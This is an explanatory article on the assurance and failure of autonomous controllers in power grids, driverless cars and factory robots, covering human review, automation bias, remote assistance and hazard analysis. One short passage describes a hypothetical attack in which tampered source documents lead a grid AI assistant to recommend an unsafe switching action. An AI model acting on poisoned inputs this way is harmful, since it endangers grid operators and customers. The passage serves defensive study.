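# Power grids, vehicles and factory robots that act without human review: how to assure them and how they fail

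## Controllers that act before a person can review them

A controller is the software or device that reads the state of a physical system and issues commands to it. Power grids, driverless vehicles and factory robots all depend on controllers, and most of their commands take effect before anyone has reviewed them. Often a person could not review them in time. A short circuit on a transmission line can wreck equipment in well under a second, and a car that needed a person's approval to brake would brake too late. In other cases a person could in principle review the commands, but there are so many, and each matters so little, that checking them would not be worth anyone's time.

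Engineers have used controllers that act without human review for about a century. By the early twentieth century, grid companies were using protection relays, which disconnect faulty equipment automatically, and a few decades later they automated the balancing of supply and demand. Factory machinery has also long had automatic emergency stops. These older devices act when a measurement passes a limit that an engineer chose, but people now hand over different kinds of decisions. Some newer controllers learned how to act from data, and a few of them must make judgements that nobody could have written out in advance, such as whether a person at the kerb is about to cross.

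### The control loop

Nearly all controllers, including household thermostats, repeat the same cycle. Sensors measure the system, the controller compares the measurement with a goal and picks a command, and a motor, valve or switch carries it out. The sensors then measure the result, which starts the next cycle.

*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), a study of software that changes how a grid's lines connect, describes the cycle in control engineering terms. A comparator computes the error, which is the gap between the goal and the grid's actual state. A gate then selects one of two modes. If the error is zero, the controller does nothing. Otherwise, a trained program picks an action, the grid moves to a new state, and the comparator computes the error again. No step in this cycle requires a person, and adding a step for human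 review would delay the action.

### A decision on the grid

The voltage on an alternating-current grid swings back and forth 50 times a second in Europe and 60 times in North America. This rate, called the grid's frequency, shows how well supply and demand are balanced. When a large power station stops supplying power, the remaining generators have to deliver more power than their turbines are feeding them, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid.

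Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, varies more locally and can be too high in one region and normal in the next. Operators control it largely with reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing any net work. Injecting reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so equipment near the problem has to supply or absorb it. Excessively high voltage played a central role in the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that turn direct current into alternating current. An older generator responds to a disturbance partly through the momentum of its rotor,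 whereas an inverter responds mostly according to its software settings.

Suppose a tree touches a transmission line and the current jumps to several times its normal value. A protection relay, which disconnects equipment when voltage, current or frequency passes a set limit, detects the jump and sends a trip signal to a circuit breaker. The breaker opens within about a tenth of a second, and the control room operators learn of it from an alarm.

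Frequency control is slower but no more open to review. Every few seconds a central program, automatic generation control, works out how far its area has strayed from its obligations and sends corrections to power stations. In North America the program uses a quantity called the area control error:

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

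Here B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much each area should contribute when the shared frequency drifts. If an area's exports are on schedule, B is −100 and the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, the error is −20. The area is therefore 20 megawatts short, and the program orders its generators to make up the difference. No operator approves the order, but people chose B and the list of participating generators, and they can switch the program off.

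### A decision at a junction

A driverless car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to track the positions and speeds of nearby objects. Its software predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds, scores several possible manoeuvres against those predictions, and sends the best one to the steering, motor and brakes.

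Suppose an automated car is about to turn across the path of a van that is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second. The van will arrive in four seconds, so if the turn takes five, the car should wait. The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. The van may be slowing because its driver also means to turn, there may be a cyclist behind it, and the pedestrian on the far side may not have seen the car. The controller estimates a probability for each of these and revises it many times a second. By the time a remote operator had understood the scene, the gap in the traffic would have gone.

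Cars that drive with nobody at the wheel operate at what the standards body SAE International calls Level 4. The system does all the driving within its operating domain (the places, weather and speeds it is approved for) and stops the car safely by itself when it cannot continue.

### A decision on the factory floor

The earliest industrial robots made almost no decisions. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the American National Standards Institute's introduction to the main safety standard for industrial robots, the Unimate arm of 1961 stored its movements as step-by-step commands and was first put to practical use in a General Motors die-casting plant. A modern welding arm that repeats a stored path is similar. The only decision it makes that matters for safety is when to stop. If a worker steps within its reach, a laser scanner detects the worker and a safety circuit stops the arm without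 human review.

Other robots have more freedom to choose what to do. An arm picking jumbled parts from a bin may use a learned model to rank possible grip points, try the best one, and move down the list if the part slips. A mobile robot that meets a pallet left in an aisle has to wait or go around it, and going around may put it in the path of someone walking the other way.

These newer controllers can differ from a relay in two ways: their behaviour is learned, and they work in surroundings that are hard to predict. An engineer can write a relay's rule on one line and test it on either side of the limit, but a learned controller's behaviour comes from training and can't be read off in this way. Engineers can still test a learned controller fairly thoroughly if it only adjusts the valves of a single piece of plant, because it works with a handful of measurements and a narrow range of commands.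 In a street, a learned controller has to cope with whatever turns up. Assurance is hardest for controllers that are both learned and exposed to such unpredictable surroundings, which today mostly means those in vehicles and the more mobile kinds of robot.

### Approval, supervision and audit

"Human oversight" can mean approval, supervision or audit. In approval, a person checks a particular decision before it takes effect, which is human review in the strict sense. In supervision, a person watches the controller act and can step in, as a safety driver does in a test car. In an audit, someone examines the record afterwards.

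Only human approval before a command runs can catch the first bad command, and even that fails when the approver has stopped really checking. Supervision helps only if harm develops more slowly than the supervisor reacts. A supervisor has plenty of time to correct a heating system that drifts out of range over an hour, but a relay acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

Auditing can at best prevent the next mistake, and it may come late. ERCOT, the grid operator that manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, uses dispatch software to set generator output and prices in the real-time market. Staff look for anomalies in the results, most of which trace back to bad input data. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT's own review of the technology, says some of these problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Audits also need records, and an expert quoted in *Utilities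 turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities would be unable to reconstruct which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why.

Remote assistance, in which staff at a distance respond to requests from a vehicle but do not normally drive it, is hard to classify among these. When a stopped car waits for a response, a person is approving that one decision. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives state figures for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, over 33.3 million miles of driving, or about once every 200 miles. The figures show no help of this kind between those stops. Passengers cannot be relied on to supervise either, since almost 48% of the miles had no rider aboard.

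### How far each domain has gone

Driverless cars are an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In September its cars completed some 1.53 million rides in California, about 51,000 a day by Hubbard's count. In November, when Waymo was operating in 15 cities, California barred it from freeways, saying its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

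In power grids, relays, inverters and automatic generation control act on their own all day, while the newer AI mostly forecasts and advises. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already uses machine learning to predict how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. Its review mentions machine-learning control of frequency and voltage only in a list of possible uses for the industry.

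The California grid operator is trying out an assistant, built on large language models, that checks requests to take lines and power stations out of service for maintenance. It flags odd entries and recommends next steps, but Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan state in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that operators keep the final decision.

Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a more ambitious adviser. One of its software agents schedules generation, while another uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and look for equipment that might fail. Language models coordinate the agents, but established engineering tools produce every number, which guards against invented results. The researchers report consistently correct answers on standard grid models, but these test cases are very different from an emergency in a live control room. GridMind is part of the Genesis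 Mission, a US Energy Department programme. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme also funds other tools to support operators in real time.

The people who would have to answer for an outage are cautious, and ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done. Performance is also a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *RL2Grid* (2025), which presents a set of test problems that universities built with European grid operators, reports that existing methods of this kind struggle with the grid's complex dynamics, long planning horizons and hard physical limits.

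The two clearest candidates for a learned controller that acts alone on a grid are in China, but neither is a confirmed case. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a voltage controller whose developers installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu province's grid company. It exchanged data with the centre's main software every five minutes and could compute a command in under 20 milliseconds. The supporting evidence comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which test the quality of the commands but do not show that any of them reached equipment without an operator's consent.

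The other candidate is a 12.8 gigawatt-hour battery cluster. ESS News' *World's largest AI-powered 12.8 GWh battery storage cluster comes online in China* (2026) describes trading agents working alongside agents that help keep the grid steady, in a "closed loop" of prediction, scheduling, trading and self-learning. This is the kind of wording vendors like, and it suggests but does not state that no person approves each trade.

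Heavy factory robots traditionally stood in fixed positions behind fences, and many still do, but newer arms and mobile robots share space with workers. ANSI notes that the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard includes requirements for this shared work that were previously in a separate document. This suggests that sharing space is no longer a special case.

The best-documented learned controllers in industry run process equipment rather than robots. In early 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant continuously for 35 days. Experienced staff had been setting the valves by hand because conventional automation could not control the column adequately. After almost a year of testing, the plant's owner adopted the controller permanently. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement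 learning for direct control of a plant. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the controller is still in use.

A larger installation followed at a Saudi Aramco gas plant, where several AI agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa trained the agents in simulation, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and solvent and about 5% in electricity, but these are the companies' own figures from an evaluation that was still under way.

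*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that went less well, run by researchers with no product to sell. A learned controller ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt for three days. Every 180 seconds it chose settings for a boiler, a storage tank and two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity. If the temperature in a separate buffer tank left its permitted range, the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range.

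In simulation, the learned controller cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 8.8 under the old rules. On the real equipment it cost slightly more than the rules, 8.6 cents against 8.3, and fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 under the rules. It left one of the two gas-fired units off throughout and kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging, which steadied the system but did not take advantage of cheap electricity.

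Three days at one site, from different starting conditions, are too few to estimate the size of that gap reliably. This evidence is still a useful check on the company announcements, and there is little else to compare them with. Lademann and colleagues found only a "very limited number" of studies that had put reinforcement learning in charge of a real industrial energy system.

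## Deciding which decisions need no human review

Before building a controller, an engineer has to list the decisions it will make and mark the ones it may make without human review. The engineer has to sort decisions rather than machines, because one machine can make both fast and slow decisions. A driverless car has no time to consult a person before braking for a child who runs into the road, but it does have time when working out how to get past a badly parked lorry.

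### Five tests

Time is the first consideration because it can settle the question by itself. If a person has no time to check a decision, the designer must automate the response or give up the process. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on the operators of automated plants, that some failures develop within seconds and need a reliable automatic response, however expensive. In her view, if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

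The next test is whether anyone can undo the decision. An operator who disconnects a healthy power line by mistake can often reconnect it within minutes, but nobody can undo a vehicle collision. In a factory, a casting that a robot drops and spoils can be replaced, but a robot that crushes a worker's hand may cause a permanent injury. A controller can make reversible decisions alone with less risk, provided that somebody notices the mistakes before the damage accumulates.

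The size of the worst outcome is separate from whether a decision can be reversed. Engineers can restore power after a blackout, but people may already have died in it. The worst outcome also depends on how many devices a decision affects. A poor setting on one heating unit wastes some gas, while a poor setting sent to every battery in a region could disturb the whole grid.

How often a decision arises also affects how well a person can review it. If automatic generation control sends corrections every four seconds, it sends 21,600 a day. The learned heating controller in Darmstadt made only 480 choices a day, but someone reviewing them all would probably give the later ones little thought. Rare decisions leave more time for review, although the reviewer will have had little practice with them.

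The last test is whether a person would have better information than the controller. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer can apply fully specified rules faster than an operator and take more variables into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following them correctly. But the operator sometimes knows about events that the controller has no data on, such as a protest outside a substation that someone has just phoned in. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, list protests, storms, fires and major public events among the things that complicate a grid operator's choices.

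These tests can conflict. The worst outcome of disconnecting a major power line may be terrible, which argues for human review, but a short circuit leaves no time for it. The controller then has to act alone, and engineers use the severity of that outcome to decide how tightly to limit its commands and how much evidence to require beforehand.

### A time budget

Mussi and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, use a quantity called the last time to decide:

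last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

The examples below compare it with the time a person needs. The figures are round assumptions that favor the person, who is already watching the right screen. In these examples, the person takes half a second to notice the problem, one second to decide and half a second to act, two seconds in all.

If the grid must clear a short circuit within 0.1 seconds and the circuit breaker takes half of that time to open, 0.05 seconds remain to detect the fault and decide to open the breaker. A person who needs 2 seconds to do this takes 40 times too long.

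An overloaded line is different, because metal heats up gradually. Suppose the line will disconnect automatically in 15 minutes, and a power station needs eight minutes to change its output enough to relieve it. That leaves seven minutes to choose a remedy. If finding one and testing it in a simulator takes three minutes, the operator has four left, which is enough for a real review.

A car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) is 100 metres from a stationary obstacle. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 25 metres, or 0.83 seconds. If it waited two seconds for a person's approval, it would travel 60 metres before braking and hit the obstacle at about 20 metres a second.

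A factory worker one metre from a robot arm walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre a second. The arm takes 0.2 seconds to halt after it receives a stop command. In that time the arm moves 0.1 metres and the worker 0.32, so the arm must receive the command while they are at least 0.42 metres apart. They are closing at 2.6 metres a second, which leaves 0.22 seconds to decide whether to stop the arm.

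Stopping a machine can give a person time to make a decision that would otherwise have to be made quickly. Once a robot arm has halted or a car has pulled over, a person can take a minute to decide what it should do next. A power grid can't be paused this way, because customers keep drawing power while the operators think.

Designers also have to calculate how much time is available for a decision when conditions are abnormal. Operators can adjust voltage slowly in normal conditions, but in April 2025 Spanish operators were still switching reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) by hand when voltages rose too fast for them.

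### The case for approval

When there is time, the case for having a person approve decisions is strong. Automated controllers learn from past events or follow rules that engineers based on them, but the worst infrastructure failures tend to be unprecedented. Sharma and Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that a system in new conditions may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People can reinterpret a situation, improvise, and weigh whose interests should come first, such as whether to restore power to a hospital before a water works.

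Approval also gives a second chance to catch ordinary mistakes. Suppose a controller proposes a harmful action once in every 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches nine out of ten harmful proposals. A harmful action then gets through only once in every 10,000 decisions, a tenfold improvement that few changes to the software would bring.

This calculation holds only if the reviewer still catches nine out of ten bad proposals after months of approving sound ones, and can see what the controller missed. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the review adds very little.

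### How reviewers perform

Bainbridge identified the main difficulties of having people monitor automation, mostly through argument supported by earlier studies of operators. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Plants have tried to hold operators' attention by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so operators see nothing unusual until the fault is beyond control.

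Then the operator has to take over, with skills that have faded from lack of use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, but someone who has only watched for years may overshoot and correct, as inexperienced operators tend to. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that picture, which an operator taking over in an emergency has no time to do.

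Experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output in place of one's own checks. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges, which were always correct, during a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended responses. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with about 3% for students without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when the gauges contradicted them.

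Control room staff might perform differently from students in a simulator, and approving a bad command is different from missing an event. Still, if a reviewer missed 41% of the harmful actions in the earlier example, about four harmful actions per 10,000 would get through instead of one. The check would still help, but much less than its designer had assumed.

A more recent study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), examined whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Similar measurements of grid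 operators or robot supervisors would be more useful here, but the evidence on them is mostly expert judgement. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. Mussi and colleagues add that present AI advisers often increase monotonous monitoring.

A further risk is AI advice that is wrong but looks routine. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action after an attacker tampers with its source documents. A tired, rushed operator accepts the recommendation because it appears to follow procedure. The operator's review then fails to prevent the unsafe action, and the operator may well be blamed for it.

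Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which performance got worse with a computer aid, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, since its operators so rarely get to practise on the real system.

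### Remote assistance

Driverless car companies have built a form of human review for slow decisions. When a Waymo car's software encounters an ambiguous scene, it sends a request to remote staff. An available agent with the right certification answers a question or suggests a path. The software checks the suggestion against its sensor data and can reject it. The software also keeps making decisions while it waits for an agent, and Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a 2026 letter that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

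Remote staff therefore play no part in avoiding collisions. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo car that struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica braked by itself. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Companies differ on whether remote staff may drive a vehicle or only give advice. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, does not allow remote staff to steer, brake or accelerate, and its trucks are designed to pull over safely if remote staff don't respond. Tesla said in its letter to the senator that staff may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

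Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way transmission delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports a worst case of 500 milliseconds for May Mobility and 333 for Zoox. It treats these delays as a serious safety risk. They would be for remote driving, because a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers nine metres during a 300-millisecond round trip. They matter far less for a stopped car awaiting advice, because the person takes longer than that to respond. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds".

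Waiting for a free agent can take longer still. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress (2026), though they have since relaxed the rule. One agent can cover 43 cars if the cars need help rarely and at different times. Waymo reports that requests for help per mile have fallen as its software has improved, which suggests that a small staff is enough on an ordinary day.

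Long delays can occur when the same event affects many cars. Suppose all 70 agents are free and each answer takes 20 seconds, so together they can handle 210 requests a minute. If 800 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits almost four minutes, and it may meet the same problem at the next junction. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a backlog of confirmation requests delayed answers and added to congestion. Neither a lower average rate of requests nor a faster connection protects against such a surge.

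Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so staff clearing the jam might have to release them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every request as independent. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre. This seems sensible, though withdrawing cars works better before a surge than during one.

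A human can also answer in time but be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who replied "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

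The senator's office cites this case as reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The case is also relevant to deciding which decisions humans should review, because the car had already stopped safely, it had no deadline to move, and the human agent's answer made the outcome worse. The investigators have not yet determined why the agent got it wrong. Until someone shows that agents recognise bus signals more reliably than the car does, their approval should not be enough to override a safe stop.

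### Oversight modes for critical infrastructure

Sharma and Pursiainen propose four oversight modes for critical infrastructure and expect one system to use several of them. In full automation, the controller acts within fixed safety limits. A "human on the loop" supervises, a "human in the loop" approves each action, and a "human in command" sets in advance the goals, limits and conditions for escalation.

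Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme works for both very fast and slower decisions. They recommend full automation where people are physically too slow, provided that the safeguards are sound, and this fits the short circuit, the braking car and the robot arm. Human approval suits the restoration of power after a blackout, because operators reconnect the grid in stages, a wrong step can bring it down again, and each step usually allows minutes for thought.

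Supervision is harder to defend. Sharma and Pursiainen assign it to steady operation, with a person ready to take over if the AI misreads a physical anomaly. The seven minutes available in the overloaded-line case leave time for that. But very little happens on the screen during steady operation, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applies. This kind of supervision needs automatic alarms to alert the person.

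The proposal leaves a similar gap in command, because it gives crisis management to people and the prevention of cascading failures to automation, yet a cascade can become a crisis within seconds. Switching from automation to human control at that point would put people in charge just when they know least about the system's state. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis. The practical answer is for people to set the priorities beforehand, such as which customers to disconnect first, and let the controller apply them.

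The European Union's AI Act allows all four modes. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it does not ban fully automated operation of critical infrastructure, but it requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which combines approval with restricted permissions, isolation from other systems and ways to reverse an action. For fast controllers, the restrictions and isolation matter more than approval, because they still work when there is no time for it.

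Another approach is to shorten the time people need to review a decision. ERCOT expects machine learning to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. This could let operators review some decisions that would otherwise be too fast for them, as long as they have time to question the advice as well as read it.

Whichever modes a designer chooses, the decisions left to people have to form a workable job. Bainbridge warned against automating whatever is easy and leaving operators with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. Mussi and colleagues similarly argue that people working with AI on the grid need tasks whose purpose they understand. Unlike someone who clicks "accept" 480 times a day, an operator who plans restoration, practises it on a simulator and approves each stage has a workable job.

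## Finding the ways the controller can cause harm

Once a designer has chosen which decisions a controller will make alone, someone has to work out how each could hurt people or damage equipment. This work, called hazard analysis, ideally starts before the design is settled, when it is easier to change. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The engineers of a nuclear power station cannot control the wind or move the nearest town, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes, so the escape is the hazard.

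### Looking for broken parts

In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst lists the ways each part can fail, such as a valve sticking open or a sensor reading zero, and follows the effects through the system. A fault tree works in the other direction, from an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that would produce it. If engineers know how often each part fails, they can calculate how likely the event is.

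Suppose an overvoltage damages a transformer only if the voltage controller fails to correct it and the protection relay then fails to disconnect the transformer. If each fails once in 1,000 times, independently of the other, both fail once in a million times. But if both rely on the same voltage sensor, and that sensor is wrong once in 10,000 times, damage is about 100 times more likely than if the failures were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a fault tree includes it only if the analyst notices the shared part.

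Leveson and Thomas describe a case of this kind from aviation. A manufacturer had calculated that cells in an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's system for clearing smoke.

Both methods suit hardware whose parts fail at random and behave the same way in the system as on a test bench. Software doesn't wear out, and it may give the same wrong output whenever the same conditions arise, so it has no obvious failure rate to put in the tree. The methods also assume that parts do not affect one another through feedback, which a controller needs in order to work.

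### A death with no broken part

In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old man at a water bottling plant in Washington State. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) gives the investigators' preliminary account. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle, which was often a strip of plastic wrapping that had torn off a pallet and stuck to the forks.

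The investigators believe the man bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered, and pulled a strip away. The forklift then resumed its task, and the forks came down on him.

The investigators reported no broken part. The sensors had detected the plastic, and the forklift had stopped and restarted as its designers intended. Under the manual's procedure, workers were to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would have kept the forklift still until someone reset it by hand. The investigators recommended training, refresher courses and spot checks. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, added that employers should write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures. A forklift that needed a manual reset after every obstacle would also have protected a worker who forgot the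 procedure or grew tired of following it each time.

Many robot deaths happen while someone is fixing a problem. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths. In 32 of them the robot struck the person while moving under its own power, and 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. An analyst who considers only normal production will therefore miss much of the danger.

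Restarting stopped equipment is still a hazard. In September 2026 a contractor died after robotic stacking equipment crushed him at a South Korean food plant. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reported that staff had stopped the equipment to deal with a fault and told workers to leave. They apparently did not notice that he was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, when they restarted it. Police were still investigating.

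### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. It looks for unsafe commands from parts that work as designed, as well as for broken parts. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements, human confusion and interactions between systems among the causes STPA can reveal. The invented example below applies STPA's four steps to a controller that keeps the voltage at a 400-kilovolt substation between 380 and 420 kilovolts. The controller can connect a reactor, which lowers the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and can order the inverters at a nearby solar farm to absorb some too.

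The analyst begins with the losses that the people affected want to prevent. Here they are death or injury, damaged equipment and customers without power. Next come the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- The voltage is outside its permitted range.
- Grid equipment is live while someone is working on it.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list of hazards to about seven to ten items and leaving out causes such as "sensor failure", because naming a cause this early makes it easy to overlook others. They also advise against using the word "unsafe", since the list is supposed to define it. Each hazard can then be rewritten as a requirement that rules it out, such as "the voltage must stay between 380 and 420 kilovolts".

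The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. Grid operators set the target voltage and can switch the controller off. The controller sends commands to the reactor and the inverters, and sensors report the voltage. Sometimes the diagram alone is enough to find a flaw. In this one, the controller receives no confirmation that the reactor has connected, and maintenance crews have no way to signal to the controller that they are working.

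In the third step, the analyst asks when each command could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action and say the list is provably complete.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the voltage controller |
|---|---|
| A needed command is missing | The voltage is 424 kilovolts and the controller does nothing. |
| The command itself causes a hazard | The controller connects the reactor while a crew is working on it. |
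| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller acts only after relays have begun disconnecting power stations. |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The reactor stays connected as demand rises, and the voltage falls below 380 kilovolts. |

The second kind includes commands of the wrong size or direction, such as absorbing too little reactive power or injecting it when the voltage is already high.

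The last step is to write causal scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a good command might not work. If the controller does nothing at 424 kilovolts, its hardware may have failed, which the older methods would also find. Its communication link may have dropped, leaving it to act on an old reading of 415 kilovolts. It may have already ordered the reactor to connect and treated it as connected without confirmation. If it is a learned controller, its training data may have contained no voltages this high.

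A good command can also fall short with every part in working order. Suppose each 50 megavars of reactive power absorbed lowers the voltage by one kilovolt. The controller needs 200 megavars to get from 424 to 420, so it orders 150 from the reactor and 50 from the solar farm. The farm's inverters have a total rating of 100 megavolt-amperes, and on this sunny afternoon they are delivering 95 megawatts, which they are set to put first. The most they can absorb is

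√(100² − 95²) ≈ 31 megavars

The total is therefore 181 megavars, and the voltage falls only to about 420.4 kilovolts, still above the limit. This scenario leads to the requirement that the inverters report how much they can still absorb and that the controller make up any shortfall elsewhere.

An engineer can complete the first three steps for a learned controller without knowing how the trained program reaches its decisions. The fourth step is harder because one possible cause is a flaw in the control algorithm, which nobody can find by reading the program. The engineer has to test for it instead.

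### A car that slowed but did not stop

The defect behind Waymo's flooded-road recall is a real example of a command of the wrong size. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, states that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop". The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems.

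The car detected the water and slowed down, so checking whether its sensors and brakes worked would have found nothing wrong. An analyst using STPA would have had to ask when braking could be too weak, and list deep water as one of those cases.

Waymo left the form's "cause" field blank. The software may have misjudged the water's depth or given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. These would need different fixes. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The regulator's acknowledgement, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the permanent remedy as still in development on 11 May.

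### Mechanisms of failure

Sorting failures by mechanism helps engineers choose a remedy. Leveson and Thomas collected clear examples from aviation, spaceflight and shipping, and the same mechanisms can arise on roads, in factories and on the grid.

In misperception, the sensors work but the controller misinterprets their readings. Airliner software blocks reverse thrust in flight, where it would be dangerous, and uses wheel speed as one of the signs that the plane has landed. One airliner landed on a runway so wet that its wheels slid over the water. The software did not register a landing, so the pilots could not use reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

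An accident can look like a perception error even when the robot perceived correctly. In November 2023, a robot at a South Korean vegetable packing plant seized a man who was inspecting it and crushed him against a conveyor belt. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), a police official rejected the explanation that the robot had mistaken the man for a box, saying that he had been carrying a box, which probably triggered the machine. If so, the robot detected the box correctly, and better box recognition would not have saved him. He needed a safeguard that kept the arms still while a person was within reach.

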